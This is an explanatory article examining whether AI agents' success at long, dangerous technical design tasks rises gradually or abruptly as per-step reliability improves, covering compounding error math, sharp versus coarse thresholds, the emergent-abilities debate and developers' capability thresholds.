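# Is there a sharp reliability threshold for dangerous technical design by AI?

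## What does the question mean, and why does it matter?

An AI agent is a system that works through a task by taking many actions in turn, such as writing code, running it, reading the result and deciding what to do next. These agents have grown steadily more reliable at single actions. A *dangerous technical design task* is multi-step technical work whose product, if successful, could cause mass harm, such as a weapon or a large cyberattack. Many of these tasks succeed only if every step in a long series, or every one of many interdependent parts, comes out right. The question is whether an agent's success at such a task rises gradually as its reliability on single steps does, or stays near zero for a long time and then climbs to a dangerous level over a very small further gain in reliability.

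A harmless example shows why a sharp threshold is a concern. Suppose an AI system designs a machine with 100 parts, taking one step per part. Nobody checks the work, mistakes are independent, and one wrong part stops the machine. One system gets 99% of steps right and another gets 99.9% right. Someone who looked over a few dozen steps from each could hardly tell them apart. But the chances multiply across steps, so the first system gets the whole machine right in 37% of attempts and the second in 90%. With 1,000 parts, the first succeeds less than once in 20,000 attempts and the second more than once in three. If the larger machine were a weapon, only the second system would look dangerous.

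The *per-step reliability*, p, is the probability that a system does one step correctly. The *step error rate*, e = 1 − p, is the probability that the step goes wrong. The *task success rate* is the probability that the whole task succeeds. The two systems differ by less than one percentage point in p but by a factor of ten in e, and much of the disagreement about sudden danger arises because some people measure the gap in p and others in e.

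In real work, an agent can make an error at one step and still complete the task. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) counts a step as an error if it is a decision that changes something, was wrong on the evidence the agent had at the time, and leads away from every path that could still solve the task. A later step can offset even an error of this kind, which is not possible in the 100-part machine. The machine also has a constant *hazard rate*, the chance of failing in the next stretch of a task given no failure so far, whereas a real agent may become more error-prone after making an error. For both reasons, *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) treats the multiplied chain only as a baseline. In that chain, a system that is 99% reliable per step has a less than 50% chance of completing 69 steps without an error.

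The *transition width* measures how abrupt the change is. It is the factor by which the step error rate, e, must fall for the task success rate to rise from 10% to 90%. For the 100-part machine, e must fall from about 2.3% to about 0.1%, a width of about 22. The 10% and 90% cutoffs are a convention, and someone worried about a weapon might care more about a rise from 0.1% to 10%.

### Three claims about abruptness

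"It will happen suddenly" can mean at least three things:

1. Success is abrupt in reliability. For a task of fixed size, a small proportional fall in the step error rate takes the task success rate from low to high.
2. Success is abrupt in the size of the design. A given system nearly always succeeds up to some size and nearly always fails a little beyond it.
3. Success is abrupt in calendar time. The task success rate goes from low to high in a period too short for anyone to react.

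Each can be true while the others are false. For abruptness in reliability without abruptness in size, consider voting. Kalai and Safra, in *Threshold Phenomena and Influences*, start from Condorcet's jury theorem: if every voter is right independently and slightly more often than not, a large enough majority is almost certainly right. Suppose that 1,001 copies of a system vote on each part of the machine, choosing between the right version and one wrong one. The whole design then succeeds 10% of the time when the copies err on about 46.8% of votes, and 90% of the time when they err on about 45.2%. That is a transition width of 1.04. Yet copies that err on 40% of votes will get a 10,000-part machine right almost as surely as a 100-part one, so nothing abrupt happens as the design grows a hundredfold. (Voting is one kind of *error correction*, any procedure that finds or outvotes errors before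 they spoil the result. The sum holds only if the copies err independently. *Correlated errors*, which tend to occur together, would survive the vote more often.)

The reverse case needs a limit on capacity. Imagine a designer that can keep track of exactly 100 parts and loses track of them all when it meets one more. At 99% reliability per step, it finishes 37% of 100-part machines and no 101-part machines, but its success on the 100-part machine still rises gradually as its error rate falls. Something similar may happen in real agents. In *World-Model Collapse as a Phase Transition*, Song and Cai (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, move objects between rooms and containers in a simulated puzzle, and varied how many rooms, containers and items it had to track. It always succeeded at size 5 and never at size 20 or above. They argue that errors accumulating one at a time would produce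 a gentler decline, and in their step-by-step records, the agent usually loses track of the puzzle's true state before it makes an invalid move. The main sizes they tested were 5, 10, 20 and 40, so the collapse could span up to a fourfold range of sizes, making it much less sharp than in the imagined case. The result also leaves open how success at one fixed size would change if the same model's error rate fell.

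How long the transition takes in calendar time depends on how fast reliability improves, which no analysis of the task can tell us. If the step error rate keeps halving at regular intervals, a transition of width w takes log₂ w halvings. For the unchecked 100-part machine, that is about 4.4 halvings, or more than four years at one halving a year and about nine months at one every two months. If a developer released a model with a fiftieth of its predecessor's error rate, the machine's chance of success could cross the whole transition in a day, even though it rises about as gradually with reliability as it could. The voting designer's transition is sharp in reliability but could still be slow in calendar time. At one halving a year, its chance of success would rise from 10% to 90% in about three weeks, but if progress stalled when the copies erred on 46% of votes, that chance would stay near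 50% for as long as the stall lasted.

### Sharp thresholds, coarse thresholds and phase changes

Mathematicians have precise terms for the first claim, that reliability changes abruptly, and they developed many of them for random graphs. In a simple random graph, each pair among a large number of points, n, is linked with the same fixed probability, independently of the other pairs. As that probability rises, how quickly does the graph go from almost surely lacking some property to almost surely having it? Perkins (2024), in *Searching for (sharp) thresholds in random structures*, works through two properties that behave differently.

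The first property is containing a triangle, three points all linked to one another. By the formula Perkins gives, the probability of a triangle is 10% when the link probability is about 0.86/n and 90% when it is about 2.4/n. The ratio between these link probabilities is 2.8, whether the network has a thousand points or a million. The second property is being connected, so that a path runs between any two points. Its ratio falls from about 1.5 for a thousand points to 1.24 for a million. Connectivity has a *sharp threshold*, meaning that the transition width shrinks towards a factor of 1 as the structure grows, while the triangle has a *coarse threshold* because its width stays a fixed factor at any size.

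The same vocabulary fits design work if errors replace links. Each step contains an error with probability e, and the property we track is whether the design fails. The mathematics requires only that errors be independent and that an extra error never turn a failure into a success. Bollobás and Thomason proved in 1987 that every property of this one-directional kind has a threshold at least in the coarse sense, and the short modern proof that Perkins reproduces gives a numerical bound. If an agent fails at a task 10% of the time, the chance of at least one failure in 22 independent attempts is 1 − 0.9²², or about 90%. Combining the errors from all 22 attempts into one design makes each step at most 22 times as likely to be wrong, and that design fails whenever any of the attempts would have failed. An agent with 22 times the error rate must therefore fail at least 90% of the time, so no task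 that meets these conditions can have a transition width above 22. The unchecked machine, which fails if one part is wrong, is almost exactly at that limit. Correlated errors violate the independence condition and can make the transition wider.

Friedgut found a criterion for whether a threshold is sharp or coarse. Roughly, according to *Combinatorial theorems relative to a random set* (2014), a property has a sharp threshold if it is determined globally rather than locally. Containing a triangle is a local property of a network, because three links are enough to form one. The failure of a machine that a single wrong part can stop is also local. The voting designer's failure on a part is global, because it happens only when errors have spread through half the copies, and a few errors aren't enough to cause it. The criterion gives a decent first guess about a new kind of task, though the theorems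 behind it concern very large structures with independent elements, and real projects don't fully meet either condition.

The word "sharp" can mislead because it is defined in different ways. Friedgut and Kalai (1996), in *Every monotone graph property has a sharp threshold*, measure a threshold's width as the gap between the link probability at which the property is unlikely and the one at which it is likely. They prove that this gap shrinks to zero as the network grows for every monotone graph property, including the triangle, whose gap is about 1.5/n. Friedgut, in *Sharp Thresholds of Graph properties, and the k-sat Problem*, divides the gap by the critical probability (the one at which the property is as likely as not), and on that measure the triangle is coarse. Kalai and Safra divide by the critical probability or by one minus it, whichever is smaller, so for a system close to perfect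 reliability they divide by the error rate.

The transition width is based on the ratio of error rates. If it were based on the difference in p, the 100-part machine's transition would seem abrupt, since p has to rise only from 97.7% to 99.9%. The ratio is the better choice if progress tends to cut error rates by a steady proportion, but someone who rejects that assumption may reasonably prefer the difference.

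In a *phase change*, a smooth change in one quantity makes a whole system behave differently in kind. *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, on the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies a book warning against building superhuman AI, gives nuclear fission as an example. The reaction in a lump of uranium dies out if each neutron leads on average to slightly less than one further neutron, and runs away if it leads to slightly more than one. This average, called the multiplication factor, moves smoothly through 1, and the physics of a single fission is the same on both sides. Perkins explains that a phase transition, in the strict sense, is a point at which some measurable quantity of an infinitely large system jumps or stops varying smoothly, so a finite system can only approximate one.

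Design work has a possible counterpart in *rework*, work that a team has to redo because another part of the design changed or proved faulty. If every correction to the machine forces 0.9 further corrections on average, one correction leads to an average of ten in all. At 0.99 it leads to a hundred. At 1.1 the expected number grows without limit, and the design may never settle. In the unchecked machine, by contrast, the designer takes the same 100 steps at every level of reliability, and only the odds of success change. The voting designer has a sharp threshold but also follows the same procedure on both sides of it. Whether real design has a critical point like the one in rework depends on its *interactions*, the dependences between two or more parts that must be right for the whole to work. Despite their title, Song and Cai use the physicists' terms only as a working framework and say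 they are not claiming a phase transition in the strict sense.

### What hangs on the answer

Developers already plan as if they will be able to see dangerous capabilities coming. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which sets out when the company will hold a model back, commits it to measurable thresholds for when a model could cause severe harm. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* lists the tracked areas as biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model at the "High" level needs safeguards before release, and one at the "Critical" level needs them during development as well, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. OpenAI says that in June 2025 it set out extra safeguards as its models approached the High level in biology. Preparing in this way works only if developers can tell that a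 model is nearing a threshold. If the threshold is coarse, weaker systems will occasionally succeed at the dangerous task, or at a slightly smaller version of it, well before any system succeeds routinely. If it is sharp, they may fail every time until they are very near the critical error rate, and any warning would then depend on someone tracking the error rate itself.

Recent ratings do not show which case holds. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* placed a model at the Critical level in cybersecurity for the first time, because with suitable tools it could discover unknown flaws and turn them into attacks on many well-defended systems without a person directing each step. Two months later, CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reported that OpenAI's specialised cyber model had gone from High to Critical between one version and the next. Because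 the scale has two named levels, that change could reflect either a large gain in capability or a small one near the line between them.

Testers have a related problem, because they can seldom run a whole dangerous task and so test pieces of it instead. Even for harmless work, it is uncertain how well results on the pieces predict results on the whole. *Beyond pass@1* (2026), a study of 23,392 runs by ten models, took one model's 75.8% success rate on short tasks and multiplied the probabilities to predict its success on tasks about four times as long. The prediction was 33%, but the model achieved only 22%. The same calculation underestimates the average for all ten models, which was 76.3% on short tasks and 50.5% on long ones, when the calculation gives only about a third. Testing pieces separately can also miss faults in how they fit together, and a machine with 100 parts has 4,950 pairs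 of parts.

The sharpness of the threshold also affects where a developer should set a limit. If the threshold is coarse, a developer can tie its limit to the task success rate and stop at, say, 10%, with much of the transition still ahead. If it is sharp, a limit at 10% leaves almost no margin, and the developer would do better to tie the limit to a quantity that changes smoothly, provided it knows beforehand where on that scale the danger begins. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed a limit of roughly this second kind, as The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) reports. He wants developers to agree not to pass certain values of perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, until they can better understand and monitor what their models do. He reports that new capabilities in cybersecurity and mathematics emerged once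 the logarithm of perplexity on OpenAI's own test data fell below 0.8, and that OpenAI expects more between 0.68 and 0.7. He also concedes that perplexity does not map directly onto tasks, which is a problem because a limit of this kind depends on that mapping.

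## How does success in a chain of steps depend on the reliability of each step?

A developer who ties a limit to a smoothly changing quantity needs a rule for converting that quantity into the chance of success at a whole task. The simplest rule, used for the unchecked 100-part machine, assumes that steps are independent and that a single mistake ruins the task. If each of n steps is done correctly with probability p, the whole task succeeds with probability pⁿ.

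If each of n steps has an error rate of e, the task success rate is (1 − e)ⁿ. When e is small, ln(1 − e) is very close to −e, so the success rate is close to exp(−ne). It therefore depends almost entirely on ne, the average number of mistakes per attempt. An agent that averages one mistake per attempt has about a 37% chance of making none, whether the task has 100 steps and e is 1% or the task has 10,000 steps and e is 0.01%. A 10% success rate corresponds to an average of 2.3 mistakes, 50% to 0.69, and 90% to 0.105. The approximation is slightly too high when e is large. For ten steps at 80% reliability, it gives 13.5%, while the exact answer is 10.7%.

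### Lusser's law and the O-ring theory

Engineers call this rule Lusser's law, after Robert Lusser, a German engineer who worked on the V-1 flying bomb and later on American rockets. In its general form, the parts may have different reliabilities, which are multiplied together to give the reliability of the whole. According to *Reliability PHA*, a set of Monash University lecture slides, the law replaced a "weak link" model, in which a system is as reliable as its least reliable part. With parts that are each 99% reliable, the weak-link model would give the 100-part machine a 99% chance of working instead of 37%.

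Accounts of how Lusser's law was discovered disagree. Høyland and Rausand (1994), in *A brief history of reliability*, write that the first ten V-1s all failed despite high-quality parts, and that Lusser, a consultant mathematician, then derived the law. They also say Wernher von Braun was in charge of the V-1, but Jones (2015), in *Reliability and Failure in NASA Missions*, describes the V-1 as the rival of von Braun's V-2. The American Spectator's *Lusser's Law*, by a journalist who had interviewed Lusser, describes him as the V-1's own engineer. The Monash slides say the law was discovered during V-2 testing. Jones adds that it may be based on earlier V-1 work by someone he calls Eric Pernchka. This is probably Erich Pieruschka, since a speaker at the *6th Joint Military-Industry Guided Missile Reliability Symposium* (1960) mentions a 1955 paper on reliability by a Dr Pieruschka of Redstone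 Arsenal, where Lusser also worked.

American missile engineers were using the rule by the early 1950s. Carhart (1952), in *Reliability in Guided Missile Systems*, calculated that a missile with 50 components in series, each 99% reliable, would work 60% of the time, and one with 300 such components only 5% of the time. He also calculated that, for the whole missile to fail at most 5% of the time, each component could fail at most 1% of the time if there were five components, and at most 0.1% if there were fifty.

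Lusser drew a much stronger conclusion, telling the Spectator's journalist in the mid-1950s that "man can never go to the moon" because too much could go wrong. Jones reports that NASA played down numerical reliability analysis during the Apollo programme because cautious estimates of component failure rates had made the chance of success look wrongly tiny. A chain magnifies mistakes of this kind. If engineers believe that every part fails three times as often as it does, their estimate will be the cube of the true chance of success, so a mission with a 50% chance will seem to have 12.5% and one with a 10% chance will seem to have 0.1%. In the same way, a rough estimate of e can make a forecast of an AI agent's success at a long task much too low or much too high.

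In 1993, the economist Michael Kremer built a theory of economic development on the same multiplication. He named it after the O-ring, the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*. Each worker in Kremer's model has a quality between 0 and 1, and the value of what a firm makes is proportional to its workers' qualities multiplied together. Total value is therefore highest when workers of similar quality work together. With two workers of quality 0.9 and two of quality 0.5, matched pairs give 0.81 + 0.25 = 1.06, while mixed pairs give 0.90. Likewise, improving an agent at one step in a chain helps much more when the other steps are already reliable.

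Kremer's quality differs slightly from p, because a quality of 0.95 can mean either a 5% chance of ruining the product or a guaranteed loss of 5% of its value. With 100 workers, a 5% chance of ruin at each step yields a perfect product about once in 170 attempts, while a guaranteed 5% loss at each step always yields a product worth 0.6% of the maximum. The average value is the same, but if the product is a weapon, an occasional perfect one is much more worrying than a series of nearly worthless ones.

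### Why the curve looks like a cliff

To find the per-step reliability needed for a given task success rate s, we solve pⁿ = s, which gives p = s^(1/n).

| Steps (n) | p for 10% success | p for 50% success | p for 90% success | Transition width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.794 | 0.933 | 0.990 | 19.6 |
| 100 | 0.9772 | 0.9931 | 0.9989 | 21.6 |
| 1,000 | 0.99770 | 0.99931 | 0.99989 | 21.8 |

When the success rate is plotted against p, the reliability of each step, the curve for ten steps climbs steadily over about a fifth of the axis. The curve for 1,000 steps stays near zero until p is above 0.99, then rises sharply within about a fifth of a percentage point. Each tenfold increase in the number of steps makes the rise about ten times as steep. Much of the intuition that dangerous capability will arrive suddenly probably comes from graphs like this.

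Measuring by the error rate removes the cliff. Taking logarithms of pⁿ = s gives n ln p = ln s, so −ln p has to be 2.303/n for 10% success and 0.105/n for 90% success. The n cancels when we divide one by the other:

ln(0.1) / ln(0.9) ≈ 21.9

Since −ln p is almost equal to e when e is small, the step error rate has to fall by a factor of about 22 however long the chain is. The approximation accounts for the small differences in the table. For a task of one step, e has to fall from 90% to 10%, a width of only 9. As the chain grows, the width rises towards a limit of 21.9. The threshold is therefore coarse. A longer chain moves the transition to lower error rates and, if anything, makes it slightly more gradual.

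Even when the threshold is coarse overall, success in a chain of steps can rise quickly while it is still low. Halving the error rate per step, e, replaces the task success rate with its square root. An agent that succeeds once in a million attempts would succeed once in a thousand after one halving, 3% of the time after two, and 18% of the time after three. It would then need four more halvings to reach 90%. The rise from 0.1% to 10%, which may matter most if the product is a weapon, takes only about a threefold fall in e, because ln(0.001)/ln(0.1) = 3. That factor doesn't depend on the number of steps, n, so lengthening the task doesn't make this rise more abrupt.

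### Which scale is fairer, p or e?

Engineers often count reliability in "nines", where 99% is two nines, 99.9% is three, and each further nine divides the error rate by ten. For chains of ten steps or more, raising the whole chain's chance of success from 10% to 90% takes about 1.3 more nines of reliability per step. A task ten times as long needs about one more nine per step to reach the same success rate. If progress cuts error rates by a constant factor each year, each additional nine takes the same amount of time, so nines are a fairer scale than percentages for judging how sudden the change would be.

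There is some reason to expect progress of that kind. Steady gains in p can't last, since an agent at 99% that gained half a percentage point a year would be perfect in two years. Results from METR, a research organisation, also provide some evidence. METR measures an agent's *time horizon*, the length of task, in skilled-human time, that the agent completes at a stated success rate. Ord, in *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?*, points out that in METR's 2025 results the horizons for 50% and 80% success had grown at almost the same rate. He explains this by a hazard rate that halves at regular intervals. The tasks were mostly software work that a computer could score, so error rates in other kinds of technical design may not fall the same way.

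The difference in p would be the right measure if progress came in equal amounts of p. For example, an agent's mistakes might come from five separate faults, each of which spoils 0.2% of steps, and its developers might repair one fault a month. Its reliability would then rise from 99.0% to 100% in steps of 0.2 percentage points. On a 1,000-step task, it would succeed less than 2% of the time with two faults left, 13.5% of the time with one left, and every time with none left, so the final repair would produce a real jump in success. Actual faults differ in size, though, and developers tend to find the common ones first, so each later repair removes fewer mistakes than the one before. That pattern is closer to a proportional decline in the error rate. The error rate could also stop falling before it reaches zero if some mistakes come from a source that nobody can remove, such as an ambiguous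 specification. The agent might then never complete a long enough chain.

### How far a given reliability reaches

The formula can also be solved for length. If an agent has reliability p and we want it to succeed with probability s, the longest chain it can manage satisfies p^H = s, so

H = ln(s) / ln(p).

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, derive this *horizon length*, rounding up to a whole step. For a 50% chance of completing the whole task, it is about 0.69/e, where e is the error rate per step. That comes to about 69 steps at 99% reliability per step, 693 at 99.9% and 6,931 at 99.99%. They conclude that even small gains in single-step accuracy can produce enormous gains in the length of task a model completes, so tests on short tasks may give a false impression that progress is slowing.

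They support the point by calculating the per-step accuracy a model would need for its horizon to keep doubling. A model that starts by getting half its steps right would need about 71%, 84%, 92%, 96% and 98% for successive doublings. The gains shrink from 21 percentage points to 2, yet each one doubles the horizon. Someone who saw only the accuracy scores might well think progress was slowing.

The arithmetic is correct, but whether these gains are small depends on the scale. Going from 98% to 99% accuracy adds only one percentage point, but it halves the error rate e and so roughly doubles the length. Sinha and colleagues also describe the growth in length as sharp beyond 80% accuracy, but the formula has no special point at 80%. The horizon is four steps at 80% and seven at 90%, and halving e roughly doubles the horizon both below and above 80%. Their graph bends because it has accuracy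 on the horizontal axis.

The horizon formula also shows how quickly success falls as a design gets bigger. An agent with 99.9% reliability per step has a 90% chance of completing about 105 steps and a 10% chance of completing about 2,301, which is again a factor of 22. Because the success rate depends almost entirely on ne, doubling the number of steps lowers success about as much as doubling the error rate. Success in an unchecked chain therefore changes as gradually with size as it does with reliability.

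Ord uses a continuous version, in which an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute that the task would take a person. Its 80% horizon, the length of task it completes 80% of the time, is then about a third of its 50% horizon, and its 99% horizon is about a seventieth. Each additional nine of required reliability, such as 99.9% instead of 99%, divides the horizon by about ten. This is why an agent that can do a day's work at 50% reliability can't do two days' work equally reliably by doing a day's work twice. If it has a 50% chance of finishing Monday's work and a 50% chance of finishing Tuesday's, it has only a 25% chance of finishing both.

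### LeCun's argument against language models

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, has used the same formula to argue that language models are the wrong way to build reliable machines. A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. If each token has a probability e of making the answer wrong, and later tokens never correct the mistake, then an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ, which shrinks exponentially as the answer gets longer. This differs from an error whose size grows by a factor of (1 + e) at every step, because (1 + e)ⁿ exceeds 1 and so can't be a probability.

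The formula doesn't limit length, because for any n, a small enough e makes success likely. For example, a 2,000-token answer is right 90% of the time if e is about 0.005%. LeCun's conclusion therefore also requires that error rates can't keep falling, and exponential decay in n is no evidence for that. Sinha and colleagues cite LeCun and start from similar assumptions, but reach almost the opposite conclusion because they let p improve.

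Critics also reply that errors in language models are not independent and can be corrected. A model can correct a wrong intermediate result a few lines after writing it. Many tokens are also harmless variations in wording, and the risk is concentrated in a few difficult decisions. If a 2,000-token answer depends on 20 such decisions, and the model gets each right 99% of the time, the whole answer is right 82% of the time. Treating all 2,000 tokens as separate steps with that reliability would give a chance of about two in a billion. So n should be the number of places where the work can go wrong, and for most tasks nobody knows that number very well.

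Dependence between errors can also make later mistakes more likely. When Sinha and colleagues planted mistakes in a model's record of its own earlier answers, the model made more mistakes afterwards, although models that reason at length before answering did not show this effect. The reply therefore shows that LeCun's formula is not a general law about language models, but it does not show that they do better than the formula predicts.

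### How the assumptions bias the result

*Failure of Complex Equipment*, an early operations-research paper, assumes that equipment fails if and only if one of its parts fails, and that parts fail independently. Using pⁿ to calculate an agent's chance of completing n steps, where p is the reliability of each step, requires the same assumptions about the steps. It also requires assuming that all steps are equally reliable and that the agent never recovers from a mistake.

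If steps have different but small error rates, the task success rate is close to e raised to minus the sum of those rates. Replacing each step's reliability with the average usually overstates success only slightly. If half of 100 steps are perfect and the other half are 98% reliable, the task succeeds 36.4% of the time, while using the 99% average for every step gives 36.6%. The overstatement is severe when the errors are concentrated in a few steps. An agent that does 99 steps perfectly but always fails the hundredth never completes the task, even though its average reliability is also 99%.

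The width stays near 22 as long as every step's error rate is small and falls in the same proportion. It is nearer to 9 if almost all the risk lies in one hard step. Some steps may also not improve as the agent does. For example, if a human helper carries out one step and gets it right 80% of the time, the task success rate can never reach 90%, however reliable the agent becomes.

Steps can also become easier or harder as a task goes on. In February 2026, Ord added a note that new analysis by Gus Hamilton shows agents' hazard rates probably decline during a task. For a task of fixed length, this hardly changes the factor of 22, which depends only on the sum of the error rates, but it does change how success falls with length. Dividing the hazard rate by some factor multiplies every time horizon by that factor only if the hazard rate is constant, although Ord claims it does so whatever the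 shape of the curve. For example, if an agent never fails in its first hour and almost always fails in the next minute, halving its hazard rate leaves its horizon at about an hour.

The formula pⁿ assumes that steps fail independently, and it usually understates the chance of success when errors tend to occur together. PTC's *Product Rule*, a help page for reliability engineers, gives the example of two equally strong parts under the same load. If the load breaks one, it will probably break the other. If they always fail together, a system that needs both is as reliable as one part alone. In that extreme case the old weak-link model is correct, and 100 steps at 99% succeed 99% of the time.

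Partial correlation can matter almost as much. An agent may understand a project better on some attempts than on others, so its error rate varies between attempts. If the variation follows an exponential distribution (mostly below the average, occasionally several times above it), the task success rate becomes 1/(1 + ne), where e is now the average error rate. On a 1,000-step task with an average error rate of 1%, this agent would succeed in one attempt out of 11, compared with about one in 23,000 if errors were independent. The transition is also much wider, spanning a factor of 81 in the average error rate. For a dangerous task, that means weak systems would succeed far more often than pⁿ implies, and success would become routine more slowly.

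**No recovery.** pⁿ also understates success because people and agents repair some of their mistakes. Carhart noted that piloted aircraft have standby components and a copilot, whereas most of a missile's components are in series, so the missile fails if any one of them does. If checking removes nine mistakes in ten at every level of reliability, the chain behaves as though e were a tenth of its real value. The transition then comes earlier but keeps its width. The width changes only if the share of mistakes that checking misses depends on e, as it does when copies of an agent vote.

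Recovery and correlation can be hard to tell apart in data. Ord notes that people attempting METR's tasks succeeded about half the time when the tasks were an hour and a half long. With a constant hazard rate, they would have succeeded at about 6% of twelve-hour tasks, but their success rate was still above 20%. They may have been better than agents at repairing earlier failures. However, the figures also pool people of different ability, and a mixture of strong and weak performers produces the same slow decline even if nobody repairs anything.

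The formula pⁿ assumes that every step is necessary and that only a faulty part can cause failure. In a real project, some steps are optional or have enough slack that a small mistake does no harm. Counting these steps makes n too large and the predicted success rate too low. If only 60 of 100 steps matter, the right formula is p⁶⁰, which has a transition at a somewhat higher error rate and about the same width. The second assumption makes the predicted success rate too high, since parts that are each correct may not work together. The plan may also be wrong. Sinha and colleagues separate planning (deciding what steps to take) from execution (carrying them out), and in their experiments they give the model the plan. An agent with a bad plan will fail however high p is on the individual steps.

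## Are sudden jumps in AI test scores real or made by the way of scoring?

Researchers have already argued at length about sudden jumps in language models' abilities, and much of that argument depends on the same compounding formula. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability *emergent* if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, and lists dozens of examples. On a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero over several orders of magnitude of training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The score then rose sharply at 2 × 10²² operations, in a model with 13 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns).

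Another test, Word in Context, asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 and DeepMind's Chinchilla did no better than guessing, even at about 5 × 10²³ training operations, and GPT-3's developers suspected that the architecture or training method was the cause. Google's PaLM then beat chance at 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations without a major change in architecture. But the next smaller PaLM used about a ninth of that compute, so the ability may have grown gradually between the two sizes. In the same year, Ganguli and colleagues argued that dangerous capabilities might also appear suddenly as models grow, as *Scaling Trends for Multi-Hop Contextual Reasoning in Mid-Scale Language Models* (2026) recounts.

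Wei and colleagues recognized that their scoring might have caused the jumps, since a test that accepts only an exactly right answer can hide steady improvement. They rescored three tasks with measures that give partial credit, and the jumps remained. They also looked at *cross-entropy loss*, which falls as a model gives more probability to the right answer. On all six tasks they examined, the loss had been improving while the test score was still near chance. But they found no simple way to predict from the loss when the score would start to rise.

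### The case that the jumps come from the scoring

In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, offered a simpler explanation. Suppose that a model's loss on each token falls smoothly as the model grows, so that its chance p of getting a token right rises smoothly. If the test accepts only an exact match, an answer of L tokens is an unchecked chain of L steps, and the model scores about p^L. For a sum with a five-digit answer, counting each digit as a token, it gives:

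| Accuracy per digit | Answers fully right | Wrong digits per answer |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | 2.5 |
| 70% | 17% | 1.5 |
| 90% | 59% | 0.5 |
| 97% | 86% | 0.15 |

The middle column seems to rise sharply between 70% and 90%, while the last column falls linearly as accuracy increases. The last column is roughly what Schaeffer and colleagues call *token edit distance*, the number of tokens someone would have to add, delete or change to correct the answer.

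A small test makes the jump look more sudden. A model that gets 30% of digits right gets about one whole answer in 410 right, so it will most likely score zero on 100 questions. On 10,000 questions it would get about 24 right, which would show that it has some ability.

Multiple-choice tests distort in another way, because a model gets full marks for a question as soon as it gives the right option more probability than any other. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) generalizes this by giving each attempt a hidden continuous score and counting it as a success if that score is above a pass mark. On a test with two options per question, a model's test score would go from 0% to 100% if its probability for the right option rose from 49% to 51% on every question at once. Real questions differ in difficulty, so the model crosses the pass mark on them at different times and its test score rises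 more gradually.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested the explanation on four models of the GPT-3 family, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they replaced exact match with token edit distance, the jump became a smooth improvement. When they kept exact match but asked many more questions, even the smallest model did better than chance. They also examined BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, using Wei's hand-labelled list of emergent abilities. Over 92% of the claimed cases used exact match or multiple-choice grading.

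That percentage is weaker evidence than it looks, because if most BIG-Bench tasks use those two measures, most jumps will occur under them whatever the cause. Better evidence comes from changing only the measure while keeping the task and models fixed. When Schaeffer and colleagues did this with Google's LaMDA models on multiple-choice tasks, the jumps disappeared. They also created apparent jumps in image classifiers that improved smoothly, by counting a set of images as right only if the model classified every one correctly.

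The partial-credit check in the 2022 paper included the measures BLEU, ROUGE and BLEURT. Schaeffer and colleagues show by simulation that BLEU and ROUGE also fall steeply when the error rate per token rises slightly, because both give credit for overlapping runs of words and one wrong word breaks several runs. The check was therefore less independent than it seemed, although their simulations don't cover BLEURT.

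*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, in turn criticizes two measures that Schaeffer and colleagues used. It objects that token edit distance rewards answers for looking right rather than for good reasoning. For example, if the right answer is 4,713, then 9,713 has only one wrong digit but is off by 5,000. The survey also objects to the numerical score used to search BIG-Bench for jumps. Four models scoring 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% would fall below the cut-off, though most people would call the last step a jump.

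Compounding can also explain only a limited amount of abruptness. The transition width of about 22 means that loss on a task must fall by a factor of about 22 for exact-match accuracy to rise from 10% to 90%. If every tenfold increase in model size halved the loss, that rise would take more than four such increases. If a model family made the rise within a single tenfold increase, either its loss on that task must have fallen much faster or the models must have changed in some way that the formula leaves out.

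### Jumps that survive a change of measure

For *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of text. They plotted scores on 12 tests against *pre-training loss*, a model's average error in predicting the training text, rather than against size. Models with the same loss got about the same scores, whatever their size. On eight tests, scores improved steadily from the start. On the other four, which were exam questions and mathematical word problems in English and Chinese, every model scored no better than guessing until its loss fell to about 2.2.

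Du and colleagues repeated the analysis on the two sets of exam questions with continuous measures. The probability that a model gave to the right answer showed the same threshold. So did the Brier score, the measure that had removed LaMDA's jumps, once they compared it with guessing. The Brier score adds up the squared gaps between a model's probabilities and the truth, so lower is better. On a four-option question, a model with no information about the answer averages 1.02 if it gives 70% to a random option and splits the rest equally, but 0.75 if it gives all four the same probability. Du and colleagues found that the score improved before the threshold, but got no better than 0.75.

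This weakens the LaMDA result, because a smooth Brier curve need not mean smoothly growing knowledge. The 2022 paper also gives evidence for this. On three multiple-choice tasks, larger LaMDA models assigned higher log-probabilities on average to both the right and the wrong answers, because their probabilities were less extreme. The averages for right and wrong answers separated only at about the model size where the test score rose. So at least part of the early improvement in loss came from the models becoming less overconfident.

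Even so, Du and colleagues found that the score climbs gradually once loss falls below 2.2, rather than jumping. Above 2.2 there is no sign of the ability, so someone watching the scores would get no warning that the climb was about to start, though they might get plenty before it ended.

Pre-training loss is the logarithm of perplexity, so the result lends some support to Pachocki's proposal to set limits on perplexity. But Du and colleagues warn that loss values aren't comparable between models trained on different text, so two developers couldn't simply adopt the same limit. They add that further training on instructions can raise scores on some of these tests, so a developer could add abilities after pre-training has set the loss.

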